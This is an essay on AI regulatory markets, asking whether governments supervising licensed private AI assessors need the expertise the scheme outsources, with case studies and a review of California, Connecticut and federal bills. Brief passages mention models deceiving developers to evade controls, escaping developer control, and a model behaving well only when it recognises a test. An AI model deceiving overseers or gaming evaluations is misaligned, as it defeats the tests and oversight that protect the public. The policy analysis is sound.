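# Whether supervising licensed private AI regulators requires the expertise the scheme meant to outsource

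## How a regulatory market divides the work, and where the objection arises

In a regulatory market, the government licenses private regulators to oversee an industry. The government decides what result it wants, such as a low accident rate, and the regulators, which can be companies or nonprofits, compete to achieve it. Each business in the industry must hire one of them and pay its fees. Gillian Hadfield, now a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, described the idea in her 2017 book, *Rules for a Flat World*. She and Jack Clark applied it to artificial intelligence in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield 2020), a preprint first released in December 2019, when Clark worked at OpenAI. Clark had moved to Anthropic, another AI company, by the time of their second preprint, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark 2023), which recast the argument around two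 failings of existing AI policy. The fullest version is a law-journal article with the same title (Hadfield and Clark 2026).

Supporters of the scheme argue that officials understand AI too poorly to regulate it well, so private regulators who understand it better should do the job under licence. These regulators would oversee the developers, the companies that build AI models. A government body, the supervisor, would still have to license the regulators, monitor them and remove the bad ones. If the supervisor doesn't understand AI either, the scheme may only have moved the problem from regulating developers to supervising their regulators.

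### One licence from start to finish

Hadfield and Clark work through an example in which the government wants to stop people from using AI models to make biological weapons. The private regulators in this example are red-teaming companies, which attack a model to find out what harm someone could do with it.

The government first announces when it expects to license private regulators and the date by which every developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) must have a paid contract with a licensed regulator. It then needs an outcome target, which states the required result but not how to reach it. For self-driving cars, the target could be an accident rate. Bioweapon risk has no agreed number yet, so Hadfield and Clark start from the principle that a licensed regulator's work should warrant "high confidence" that state-of-the-art attacks on a model would not make it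 easier for non-state actors to produce certain toxins. The experts who make up the licensing agency decide what counts as high confidence and as state of the art.

Red-teaming companies apply for licences, and the experts license those whose methods convince them. A developer then signs a contract with one licensed company. This private regulator sets the technical requirements, such as which tests to run, who runs them and with what attack software. The government can also authorise it to collect fines. The developer may switch to a cheaper or more efficient rival, but should not be able to find a more lenient one, because every licence-holder has to meet the same target.

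In the example, the experts enforce that last condition by re-examining the licence-holders, fairly often at first, and they turn the general principle into more specific requirements as they learn. Hadfield and Clark suggest more concrete audits for other industries. For instance, a government could check random samples of bank transactions for money laundering and attribute what it finds to the private regulator responsible for those banks. When a private regulator fails its audit, the supervisor can attach conditions to its licence, suspend it or revoke it.

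This arrangement depends mostly on the group of experts. Methods of attacking AI models change quickly, and someone who can't keep up can't tell a state-of-the-art attack from last year's. Hadfield and Clark do not explain where the government would find such experts or why the experts would take the job.

### The two deficits

Hadfield and Clark use "technical deficit" to mean that AI rules lack technical detail. Under Canada's toy regulations, by contrast, a doll fails if its outer fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within one second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. A manufacturer can design a doll to pass that test. AI laws and guidelines instead call for systems that are "fair", "robust" or "explainable", and nobody has settled what software must do to meet those terms. Governments have mostly hoped that industry standards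 bodies would fill in the detail. So far, the main standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, requires a company to set its own objectives, assess its own impacts and keep records, which leaves the company to answer the technical questions.

Hadfield and Clark put the problem more bluntly in their 2023 preprint, writing that AI systems are often "simply too complex to be understood by politicians, bureaucrats, and judges". A supervisor who never writes detailed rules can avoid the problem if it is only that rules lack detail, but if officials can't understand the systems, the supervisor starts with the same handicap as any other official.

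There is also some evidence that a state can write detailed technical rules when it wants to. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard that requires chatbot developers to keep banks of test questions. A model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer. The standard is as concrete as the rule about dolls, but they point out that no one yet knows how it affects the quality or cost of the systems.

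Hadfield and Clark's second complaint is that industry-written standards create a democratic deficit, because private people make choices that belong to the public. This did little harm when engineers were agreeing on screw threads, but it does more when a committee decides how to measure whether an algorithm discriminates by race, a question that elsewhere goes to judges, juries and specialised agencies. Most members of the international committees work for the companies that will adopt the standards, and the public usually has to pay to read them. Hadfield and Clark spent about $2,500 on fourteen. The same complaint applies to safety work inside AI companies, where executives choose the goals, even if the work is excellent.

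A regulatory market is meant to fix both deficits by having elected governments choose the goals and private specialists find the methods. Hadfield and Clark expect the specialists to build better tools than a government would, mainly because of money and incentives. In the 2019 preprint, Clark and Hadfield noted that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion. They hoped that a paying market for oversight would draw safety researchers from the big laboratories into start-ups, and suggested that OpenAI's safety team could become one. Private regulators might also get a closer look at a developer's data, since companies share data more readily with each other under contract than with the state.

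By 2026 Hadfield and Clark had strengthened the claim, arguing that even if governments could recruit top engineers, those engineers would lack the incentives and support to invent new regulatory technology. They offer little evidence for this beyond a general view of what the public sector is good at, and it is in slight tension with their own account of the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body charged with developing safety tests. But someone in government still has to be able to tell whether the tools work, even if Hadfield and Clark are right about who should invent them.

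### What stays with the government

The government keeps four tasks. The supervisor or the legislature sets the outcome targets. The supervisor then decides which applicants to license, detects lax regulators, and punishes them firmly enough to deter the others. A lax regulator is one that passes clients it should have failed, whether through low effort, low skill or a wish to keep their business. Hadfield and Clark add a fifth task, maintaining the market, because competition no longer works as intended if one private regulator becomes too dominant or switching becomes too expensive.

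Detecting poor work by private regulators is unusually important in this scheme because developers choose and pay the regulators that judge them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* identifies this arrangement as the main design flaw of current proposals. A regulator that gives a developer a failing assessment may lose that developer's business. The only strong deterrent to leniency is the fear of losing the licence, which depends on a supervisor who can recognise poor work.

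Some supporters describe the division of work as though the government could stay out of the technical side. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman review older arrangements, such as the supervision of American stockbrokers, and conclude that "Technical expertise is supplied by the private sector." They say the state supplies legitimacy, minimum requirements, liability rules and licences. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed assessors of AI, which it calls independent verification organizations (IVOs). But Hadfield and Freedman also want the government to revoke an IVO's licence once technological change has made its methods obsolete. An official can't do that without knowing what the current methods are and why the old ones stopped working.

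The Cato Institute (2026), an American think tank, describes a related scheme in which accredited evaluators test models and a federal agency oversees the system "without attempting to reproduce the labs' expertise". But the agency would also approve or review the most consequential standards and have the final word when a decision could keep a model off the market, and these decisions are at least partly technical.

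### Four kinds of knowledge

"Expertise" is too broad a term to settle this question, because building AI models, testing them, inspecting companies and making policy require quite different knowledge.

Very few people outside the leading companies know how to build frontier models, which requires understanding training methods, data, computing hardware and what happens when an engineer changes any of them. Hadfield (2026) points out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that academic and public researchers can't reproduce the largest models themselves, and that trade secrets and confidentiality agreements cover much of the remaining knowledge.

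Testing models is a separate skill from building them, although the two overlap. A good tester can design an attack and judge whether a model that failed at a dangerous task lacks the ability or only needed a better prompt. Developers employ such people, as do independent nonprofits that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research.

Auditing an organisation is more familiar work. An auditor checks whether records match what happened, whether staff are independent of the people they assess, and whether the company followed its own procedures. Financial regulators do this routinely, and much of their skill carries over to a new industry.

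Judging acceptable risk means deciding how much danger to tolerate for what benefit, and nobody is an expert in that the way an engineer is an expert in engines. Legislators, courts and voters have the best claim to decide, and Hadfield and Clark's democratic argument rests on keeping the decision with them. But those deciding still need someone to tell them honestly how large the danger is.

### The objection in two strengths

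The strong form of the objection is that supervising private regulators takes the same knowledge as regulating developers directly. The government should license a private regulator only if its methods would catch a dangerous model. To judge this, officials have to know what dangerous models can do and which tests reveal it. But officials who knew that could write the requirements themselves. The government therefore has to hire the same scarce experts either way, though using private regulators may still save it money or time.

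Some of the best support for this comes from the 2019 preprint. Its worked example is commercial drones, whose image-recognition software an attacker can fool with slightly altered inputs. Clark and Hadfield wrote that defending against such attacks takes "the same levels of expert analysis" as building AI systems, and gave this as the reason the solutions would come from private researchers at the leading edge. But they also suggested that governments might check the private regulators of drones by carrying out their own attacks on the algorithms or data. For that, governments would need staff or contractors nearly as expert as those researchers.

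The weak form of the objection is that supervision takes less knowledge than direct regulation, but still more than governments have. Recognising a sound method is usually easier than inventing one. Licence applicants supply their own evidence, and Hadfield and Clark expect rival private regulators to expose each other's cheating. They also expect a government to find five or ten regulators easier to watch than 1,000 companies. These factors reduce the expertise a government needs, but they don't show that any government has enough.

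Governments seem to start with little expertise in AI. Hadfield writes that they know mostly what companies have chosen to disclose about how the newest models are built and behave. In a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, von Knebel reports that regulators struggle to recruit specialists because private employers pay more. The brief also warns of informational capture, in which officials come to depend on the industry for their understanding of the facts. A supervisor that learns about AI only from the private regulators it oversees would depend on them in the same way.

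The weak form is much easier to defend as a general claim. Where results show up quickly, as with road accidents, a supervisor can count crashes without knowing how the car's software was trained. With bioweapons, no one wants to wait for the outcome, so the supervisor has to judge the private regulator's methods in advance, and the strong form comes closer to being true. Even then, it overstates how much of the outsourced expertise the supervisor needs. A supervisor would need people who can test models and people who can audit organisations, but probably few who know how to build a frontier model from scratch.

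### What Hadfield and Clark concede

Hadfield and Clark accept the weak form of the objection in their 2026 article. They write that supervision will still require governments to "increase their own access to in-house technical expertise", and that the difficulty of recruiting experts into government "might be mitigated" but "will not be eliminated". They do not estimate how many experts a supervisor would need or say which skills matter most.

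The proposal did not always say explicitly that governments need this expertise. All three versions say that a private regulator that fails the government's tests could lose its licence, and each then explains what this requires of governments. In 2019 and 2023, the requirement was a competitive market, with enough business to support several private regulators and easy switching between them. The 2026 article puts a new requirement ahead of that one, the "regulatory models and technical expertise" to evaluate what private regulators achieve. Its passage on recruitment is also new.

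Clark and Hadfield asked for strong supervision from the start. In 2019, citing the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and Boeing's 737 MAX, they called for agencies with "budget and the capacity to resist capture", which means money and independence. Their remark that regulation is only as good as governments' "capacity and willingness" to regulate could be read to include expertise, but they did not say so explicitly. Others had explicitly called for expertise before the 2026 article appeared. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?* reports on a workshop of 33 experts that Hadfield led in Toronto in April 2024. Its list of what needs more work starts with government capacity and includes "stronger technical expertise" to oversee the private regulators.

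Hadfield has offered a partial answer, in a separate proposal, to where the expertise might come from. In July 2023 Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly called for a national registry of frontier models. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how large each model is, what data they trained it on, which safety tests they ran and what they know about its abilities and risks. Hadfield wants the registry staffed so that officials learn from these disclosures, and hopes it could become the "seed crystal" of later regulatory agencies. Officials would at least stop depending on what companies volunteer, but they would still need some skill in testing to know whether a developer had run the right tests.

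## Setting outcome targets that a government can check

Setting outcome targets is a form of performance-based regulation. In most such schemes, the regulated company, rather than a private regulator, decides how to reach the required result. Either way, the government needs a target it can check.

*Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003) gives the example of plants beside railway tracks. A government could require railways to keep the plants from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view, or it could require a gap of at least three feet between plants and track. An inspector needs judgment to apply the first rule and can check the second with a tape measure, but whoever set the distance had to know enough about fires and sightlines to choose three feet.

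The article reports on a 2002 workshop of researchers and officials from a dozen American agencies. Many of them agreed that performance-based rules work well when someone can measure actual results, for example with a monitor on a smokestack. Several expected more trouble with rare catastrophes, where regulators can only predict performance. One participant warned that a government might have to watch each firm so closely that it would be "essentially running everything again". The article adds that the government may sometimes need about as much knowledge for a good performance standard as for a good prescriptive one. That is close to the strong form of the objection to regulatory markets, though it rests on officials' experience. Coglianese and Nash looked for systematic studies comparing performance standards with other kinds of rule and found none.

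Who does the measuring also matters. *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May 2004) describes the meat inspection system that the United States introduced in 1997. Government inspectors took samples and government laboratories tested them for Salmonella, against limits that the government could enforce. Scientists lacked the data to set similar limits for E. coli, so the plants tested for it themselves and inspectors mainly checked that they had done so. One beef plant had repeated problems from January 2001 until the summer of 2002 without inspectors taking action. Its owner, ConAgra, then recalled 19 million pounds of meat linked to an E. coli outbreak. One lapse doesn't prove that testing by the plants was to blame, but the arrangement left the government with less information to act on.

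A precise limit doesn't help if the measurements are wrong. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, points out in *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017) that Volkswagen evaded American limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years. The limits were clear, but the government didn't notice that the cars exceeded them. In New Zealand the problem came before measurement, because nobody had turned the required result into something an inspector could measure.

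### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand replaced its detailed building rules with a performance-based code on 1 January 1993. Layton explains in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the government wanted builders to innovate and become more efficient. The government also let private certifiers, approved by the national Building Industry Authority, compete with local councils to inspect and approve buildings. The arrangement resembled a regulatory market, except that the certifiers checked buildings against the national code rather than writing their own technical requirements.

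The code required "adequate resistance" to moisture from outside. Walls had to keep out water that could cause damage or undue dampness, according to the Department of Building and Housing's *New Zealand Building Code Clause E2 External Moisture*. The goal is easy to understand, but an inspector looking at a new wall can't see whether it will be damp in five years. The authority had published supporting documents, but an official inquiry later found that they lacked "any objective or quantitative guidance", according to excerpts that Laxon edited for the *New Zealand Herald*.

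From the mid-1990s, builders put up many Mediterranean-style houses without eaves. They often fixed the cladding to the timber frame with no drainage gap, and from 1995 they often used untreated timber. Rain got in through cracks and joints, could not get out, and rotted the frames. May reports that councils and private certifiers were "incapable of gauging performance" when builders used these newer cladding systems. According to Laxon's excerpts, inspectors depended on product appraisals, often from an industry-run research association, and many of these supposedly independent appraisals relied heavily on the manufacturers' own claims.

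The first signs of trouble appeared in the mid-1990s, but the authority did not appoint an inquiry until February 2002. According to the New Zealand Government's *Government strengthens BIA, welcomes Hunn report*, the authority did not tell the responsible minister about the leaks until 30 April of that year, and its chairman later apologised. The inquiry's *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings* (Hunn, Bond and Kernohan 2002) found that the authority had too few staff and had taken a low-key, administrative view of its job.

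When the main report came out, the minister said the problem lay less in the code than in "determining when buildings comply with it" (New Zealand Government, *Building report 'sobering' says Minister*, 2002). He also welcomed the report's finding that no building built to the code had leaked. That remark was less useful, because a house whose walls let in damaging water breaches the code by definition, so the finding was close to a tautology.

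Consultants at PricewaterhouseCoopers later estimated that about 42,000 homes had failed (the range was 22,000 to 89,000) and that repairs would cost NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 dollars. Layton warns that this is the repair bill, not the net cost of the reform, and thinks the reform could conceivably still have done more good than harm. *Weathertight homes*, a case study by the government ministry MBIE, mentions other things that went wrong at the time, including a building boom and the end of the apprenticeship system.

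May doesn't blame performance-based regulation as such either. Similar leaks occurred in Vancouver under more prescriptive rules, but the authorities there suspended use of the cladding until the code was updated. May thinks houses would also have leaked under New Zealand's old system, but that someone would very likely have dealt with the leaks before they became a crisis. He attributes the failure more to an unwillingness to spend money on oversight than to technical impossibility. New Zealand is an easier case than AI in one respect, because people already knew a good deal about keeping rain out of houses.

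### Harms that officials can count

Hadfield and Clark's accident rate for self-driving cars is close to an ideal outcome target, because police, hospitals and insurers often record crashes whether or not the car company wants them to. Suppose the limit is one injury crash per million miles, and one private regulator's clients drive 50 million miles a year. If they just meet the limit, they should have about 50 crashes. Chance alone would rarely push the number above 65, so 100 crashes would show that something was wrong. Somebody would still have to verify the mileage and allow for difficult roads, which is ordinary statistical work.

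The bioweapons example is much harder. Nobody can count the attacks that a private regulator prevented, so Hadfield and Clark rely on the "high confidence" of an expert panel. Even a long record without a catastrophe can't replace the panel's judgment, as simple arithmetic shows.

Suppose that every developer causes catastrophes at the same constant rate, r per year, and that one catastrophe does not make another more or less likely. The probability of seeing none in N developer-years is then e^(−rN). Statisticians usually set the upper bound on r at the rate that would produce such a clean record only 5 percent of the time. Setting e^(−rN) equal to 0.05 gives rN ≈ 3, so the 95 percent upper bound is about 3/N per year.

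Five developers operating for three years provide 15 developer-years. If no catastrophe occurs in that time, the upper bound on the rate is 3/15, or 0.2 catastrophes per developer per year. Three years without a catastrophe would therefore barely rule out an average of one a year across the five developers. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 per developer per year would take 3,000 developer-years, or 600 years with five developers.

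The record is even weaker evidence about any single private regulator. One with a single client would have three developer-years of data after three years, which gives an upper bound of one catastrophe a year. The supervisor could not tell a careful private regulator from a lax one on that evidence. Even that bound assumes that the risk stays constant. Developers replace their models every few months, and a clean record for last year's models may be weak evidence about a model with new abilities.

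### Choosing a proxy

A supervisor that can't wait for harm to occur has to measure something that tends to accompany it. Nuclear regulators face a similar problem because meltdowns are too rare to use as a measure of safety. May describes how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to track unplanned reactor shutdowns, the availability of safety systems and releases of radioactive material. These measures provide enough data to compare plants. The commission also relied on inspectors, who spent about 5,000 hours a year on a typical two-reactor plant. Of the commission staff who answered questions about the new approach, 60 percent thought it would reduce safety margins.

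One possible outcome measure for AI is the number of safety incidents that developers report. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that had not become law by early December 2026, developers would report "critical safety incidents". These include the theft of a model, loss of control over it, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A supervisor could count the reports, but a low count might mean that a developer is careful or that it is bad at noticing thefts and deception.

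Test results are the other obvious proxy, and they solve the shortage of data because a tester can attack a model thousands of times in a week. If 3,000 attacks all fail, the same formula puts the success rate below about 1 in 1,000 per attack. But that bound holds only for attacks like the ones in the test, and it may be irrelevant if an outsider invents a new technique next month. Someone has to decide which attacks are realistic, how much time and money the testers should get, and when the set of attacks is out of date. These decisions require people who test models for a living and, for bioweapons, biologists who know which steps are hard for an amateur.

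China's standard for chatbots shows how precisely a government can define an outcome target when it sets the test in advance. Under the 2024 version that Hadfield and Clark describe, a developer must compile a library of at least 10,000 keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 questions for checking generated content. It also needs at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first group and no more than 5 percent of the second.

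The 5 percent cap on refusing harmless questions is a sensible precaution, because without it a developer could pass by building a model that refuses everything. Coglianese describes a similar problem with American medicine bottles, which at first only had to be child-resistant. Companies complied, but many adults found the bottles so hard to open that they left the caps off, which increased the danger to children. Regulators took years to add a requirement that adults be able to open them.

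An official can check the Chinese percentages by counting, but the result depends on which questions are in the bank, and the developer compiles it. A bank of crude questions would be easy to pass, and an official would need to know what a difficult question looks like to notice the problem. Even with a good bank, a model can answer 25 out of 500 forbidden questions and still meet the limit. That failure rate may be tolerable for offensive jokes, but hardly for instructions on making a toxin. If each attempt at rephrasing a dangerous request had a 5 percent chance of success, someone who tried 14 times would have about an even chance of getting an answer. A developer could also train its model to refuse the kinds of question in the bank without making it safer in general, which Coglianese calls "teaching to the test". A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would also pass.

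Researchers have not agreed on better tests for the most serious dangers. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines a proposal for a federal AI law that OpenAI published in June 2026 and finds no agreed methods for evaluating whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Khan also finds no accepted way to measure the risk of losing control of a model, or how far AI is speeding up its own development. OpenAI's proposal would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models, develop the missing methods with the companies it evaluates. Hadfield and Clark similarly describe efforts to identify bioweapon risks as in their "very early days".

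Existing tests can still be useful despite the lack of agreed methods. If a tester gets working instructions for a toxin out of a model, the supervisor has learned something important, whatever experts think of the test as a whole. Good results are hard to interpret, because a supervisor who reads only the score can't tell whether the model is incapable or the tester made little effort. A supervisor could therefore use today's tests to reject some unsafe models with confidence, but would have much less basis for declaring the rest safe, which Hadfield and Clark's target of "high confidence" requires.

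### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The FRONTIER Act instead states the whole goal in one sentence and leaves the choice of tests for later. Under the bill's July 2026 text, a developer's mitigation of catastrophic risk is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh that risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Representative Lori Trahan has since put forward a revised version of the bill, as Transformer reported in December 2026 in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

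The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office calls this definition of acceptable mitigation the benchmark for assessments by IVOs, the licensed assessors. The government would have to apply the benchmark too. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could license an applicant only after finding every element of its plan adequate to ensure that the models it assesses meet the benchmark. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if those models fell short, unless the IVO had already identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

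Probably no one could calculate whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks. Suppose a model produces $50 billion of benefits a year and might contribute to a pandemic costing $1 trillion. The benefits outweigh the risk if the chance of the pandemic is below 5 percent a year. A clean record at five developers over three years can't rule out a rate of 20 percent, while an optimistic expert might put the chance at 1 in 100,000. The expected loss is then between $10 million and $200 billion a year. The model passes at the low end of that range and fails badly at the high end, and no existing test can narrow the range enough to show whether it passes.

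The benefits are uncertain as well. The developer knows the most about how people use its model but has a strong incentive to be optimistic about its value. An assessor would also have to decide what to compare the model with, because last year's model may already provide most of the same benefits. Many of the people a catastrophe would kill may never have used the model. Economists can estimate a monetary value for such deaths, but whether commercial gains can justify the risk is a moral question, and the definition doesn't specify how to weigh the gains against the deaths.

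Read literally, the benchmark could also let a very useful model pass without a cheap safeguard that would halve its risk, because the model's benefits would outweigh the risk anyway. The Under Secretary might be able to prevent this, since the bill also calls for minimum requirements for assessments and for developers' safety frameworks. But writing sensible minimum requirements takes the kind of technical knowledge that a broad statement of the goal seemed to make unnecessary.

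In practice, each licence applicant would propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods for applying the definition, and expert panels could advise the Under Secretary on whether to accept them. The definition would set the goal, but these experts would choose the proxies for it. The Under Secretary could learn little from events about whether a licensed IVO had applied the benchmark correctly, because a reckless decision might not cause a catastrophe that year, and one could happen even after a reasonable decision. To revoke a licence before any disaster, the Under Secretary would need an estimate of the risk that was more credible than the IVO's.

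### How much of this is politics

Supporters of regulatory markets can reply that setting goals is a political job that needs little technical skill. A legislator can decide that a 1 percent yearly chance of a pandemic is too high without knowing how engineers train a model. Hadfield and Clark give the example of steam boilers, which sometimes exploded on riverboats in the early nineteenth century. Everyone agreed the boilers should not explode, and the private Franklin Institute worked out standards for their design and maintenance in 1836.

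The reply is right about the choice of goals, but a supervisor also needs a way to tell whether a private regulator has reached them. With boilers, anyone could see or hear a failure. New Zealand's politicians easily agreed that houses should be dry, but the code still failed. American regulators had an equally uncontroversial goal when they first required airbags. They tested the bags with dummies the size of an average adult man, and Coglianese recounts that bags that met the standard created additional risk for children and smaller adults. Avoiding this mistake in the choice of dummy would have taken someone who understood how airbags affect smaller bodies.

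Politicians and officials also tend to avoid deciding how much risk is acceptable, though that decision is properly theirs. May cites a survey of American officials who help write building codes, in which only 20 percent were comfortable naming a number for acceptable loss of life in fires. When nobody names a number, the experts who apply the rule end up setting the level of protection, as May observes fire engineers do through their own sense of good practice. An AI licensing panel with no instruction beyond "high confidence" would likewise decide how much risk the public has to bear, although one purpose of a regulatory market is to keep that decision with elected governments.

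A legislature could reduce the problem by setting the highest probability of a given disaster that it will tolerate and leaving the panel to decide which test results meet that limit. The legislature would then need honest advice but few technical staff of its own. The panel would permanently need people who understand testing and the particular danger, because a score that was reassuring for one generation of models may mean little for the next. Khan warns that an agency which keeps updating its standards is continuously open to influence by "the most technically capable party before it". In a regulatory market, that party could be a large developer or one of the private regulators whose work is measured against those standards.

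Khan counts the government's classified intelligence and its expertise in biological and other weapons as assets, and knowing what attackers can do is an important part of choosing a realistic test. But the specialists with this knowledge mostly work in other agencies, and Khan finds that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to use it in evaluating AI models do not yet exist in usable form.

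## Deciding which private regulators deserve a licence

A supervisor with an outcome target still has to decide which applicants can meet it. It can check an applicant's staff, independence and written procedures. It can also review the applicant's methods and judge whether they would catch an unsafe model. Most licensing schemes involve some of both, but the two jobs require very different knowledge.

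When a red-teaming company applies for a licence to test models for bioweapon risk, an official checks its credentials by reading the CVs of its biologists and programmers, finding out who owns and funds it, and asking how it stores dangerous results. This is mostly ordinary audit work. But the company could pass these checks even if its excellent staff rely on outdated attacks.

Even CVs are hard to judge, because AI testers have no equivalent of an accountant's professional licence. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a letter in which four business groups called today's AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and complained that it lacked comprehensive standards and a robust framework for auditors' professional conduct. An official therefore has to decide which jobs, publications or past findings show that a person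 can test a model, and that already takes some knowledge of testing.

A reviewer of methods has to go much further and ask whether the testers can try each model with its safeguards switched off, and what result would lead them to fail a client. Judging the answers takes the same mix of model testers and biologists as choosing tests for an outcome target. Even then, an applicant may describe a good method and later carry it out carelessly. Reviewers may also reject a sound method because it is unfamiliar. That would be especially damaging in a regulatory market, whose supporters expect private regulators to invent methods the government doesn't know.

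### What California will check

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, although AI Frontiers had reported that the bill failed. The signed text, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for "designating" IVOs, the law's word for licensing them. Developers don't have to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm caused by a model, an audit that followed the identified standards counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

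The agency must consider at least four things about an applicant: whether it can assess an AI system's risks and identify the metrics and methods it uses to do so, whether its staff have "sufficient technical expertise", whether it manages conflicts of interest, and whether it is independent of the companies it assesses. Only the first clearly requires the agency to review the applicant's methods.

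Applicants must also submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. But the law sets no minimum standard for these, and no limit on how much risk a model may pose and still pass. It seems to allow the agency either to ask outside testers to try out each applicant's methods or simply to confirm that the applicant has described some.

The agency also has to write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. Under the law, it must consider departures from appropriate standards, misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. Someone who audits organisations could investigate most of these. The first version of the bill would also have let the state act when new technology had made an IVO's methods obsolete or when a model it had certified caused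 significant harm, but the law's list omits both grounds. The agency could perhaps treat obsolete methods as incompetence, but it would first have to notice that they were obsolete. Each IVO will summarise its methods in an annual report, from which it may remove trade secrets.

Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. According to CIO Dive, it creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. These standards again mostly concern credentials.

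### How the bill came to ask for less

The first version of the bill gave the state attorney general a much harder task. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the attorney general would have had to decide whether an applicant's plan "ensures acceptable mitigation of risk". The plan would have had to cover cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, manipulation of people, and models that act autonomously or leave their developer's control. The attorney general would also have had to weigh the "viability and rigor" of the applicant's evaluation methods.

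The bill gave this full review of methods to an office of lawyers. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the review required technical expertise and that the attorney general's office was the wrong place to find it. The committee's staff reported that several groups had similar doubts. The attorney general could not have changed an applicant's plan and would have had to approve at least one applicant. Opponents pointed out that this duty seemed to apply even if no applicant met the requirements. A mistake could have been expensive for the public, because certification would have given developers a nearly complete defence against claims for injury and property damage. The bill's author agreed to weaken that defence to a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which evidence could rebut.

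Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the bill, told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations had the expertise to qualify, and counted itself among them. If that was right, many of the people best able to judge an applicant's methods worked for a rival applicant.

By January 2026 the bill had moved the decision to a new commission within the Government Operations Agency. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the commission would still have had to decide whether a plan ensured acceptable mitigation of risk. It would also have compared testing methods and certification schemes from different organisations. According to the legislative digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the commission's duties included providing technical expertise on AI. The work would have required as much knowledge as before, but the state would at least have had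 a specialised body to develop it.

The June version would have required even more. A seven-member commission would have written the standards that auditors apply, including an "advanced" standard for systems that go well beyond legal requirements. Although the scheme was voluntary, the commission would have had to describe what makes an AI system safe in medicine, finance, transport and other fields, which is close to the work of a direct regulator. The bill reserved one seat for an academic who researches AI safety, two for businesses, and the rest for civil society, workers, the state accountancy board and the attorney general.

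The Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could have the expertise to evaluate standards in so many fields. This is a little unfair, since commissions usually have staff, and the Assembly committee suggested adding staff or using working groups. But the Chamber was right that the members alone would not have had the expertise.

The final law dropped the commission and most of its duties. The Government Operations Agency must consider existing standards but doesn't have to write its own standards for safe AI, and it no longer has to find that an applicant's plan makes the risk acceptable. The legislature made the job manageable for a general-purpose agency mostly by removing the hardest questions. As a result, developers, courts and the public can infer less from a designation, which may show that an IVO is independent and has qualified staff without showing that its tests would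 catch a dangerous model.

### Connecticut's applicants propose their own targets

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), passed in the spring, creates a pilot programme in which the state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs. The provision takes effect in October 2027, and the pilot ends in March 2031. The department does not specialise in AI, and the same act gives it enforcement work on cannabis licences.

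An applicant must list the harms it wants to prevent and, for each risk, propose a definition of the acceptable level. It must also propose metrics, a target for each, the data behind the targets, and a way to check that models keep meeting them. California's law requires less detail about methods. But the act gives the department no test for deciding whether a proposed level of risk is low enough, or for choosing among applicants if more than five apply.

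Under the act, the applicant proposes the outcomes and the department accepts or rejects them, so the state has real control only if its officials can recognise a lenient proposal. Fathom described the pilot differently in a press release, saying that "the state sets outcome-based safety goals" and private organisations develop the technical criteria. Hadfield, quoted in the same release, also said that government sets the outcomes.

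Comparing the applicants' proposed numbers isn't enough, because they depend on how hard the test questions are, just as China's refusal rates depend on the question bank. An applicant that allows dangerous medical advice in 1 in 10,000 test conversations may let through worse chatbots than one that allows it in 1 in 1,000, if the first applicant's questions are easier.

An earlier act, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), gave the department a bigger role. The department would have signed a memorandum of understanding with each IVO, defining the harms it covered and setting minimum standards for its audits. The later act replaced this version of the pilot, as an official bill analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) confirms, and each IVO now sets its own minimum standards. The department avoids a technical negotiation it might have been poorly equipped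 to conduct, but it also loses its best opportunity to insist on better methods before granting approval.

The commissioner who runs the department can revoke an approval if the IVO's process is "ineffective or misleading". The commissioner can also revoke it if a verified model has caused the kind of harm the IVO meant to prevent, and the harm reflects a material deficiency in the IVO's methods. Some of the technical review may therefore happen only after a model has caused harm.

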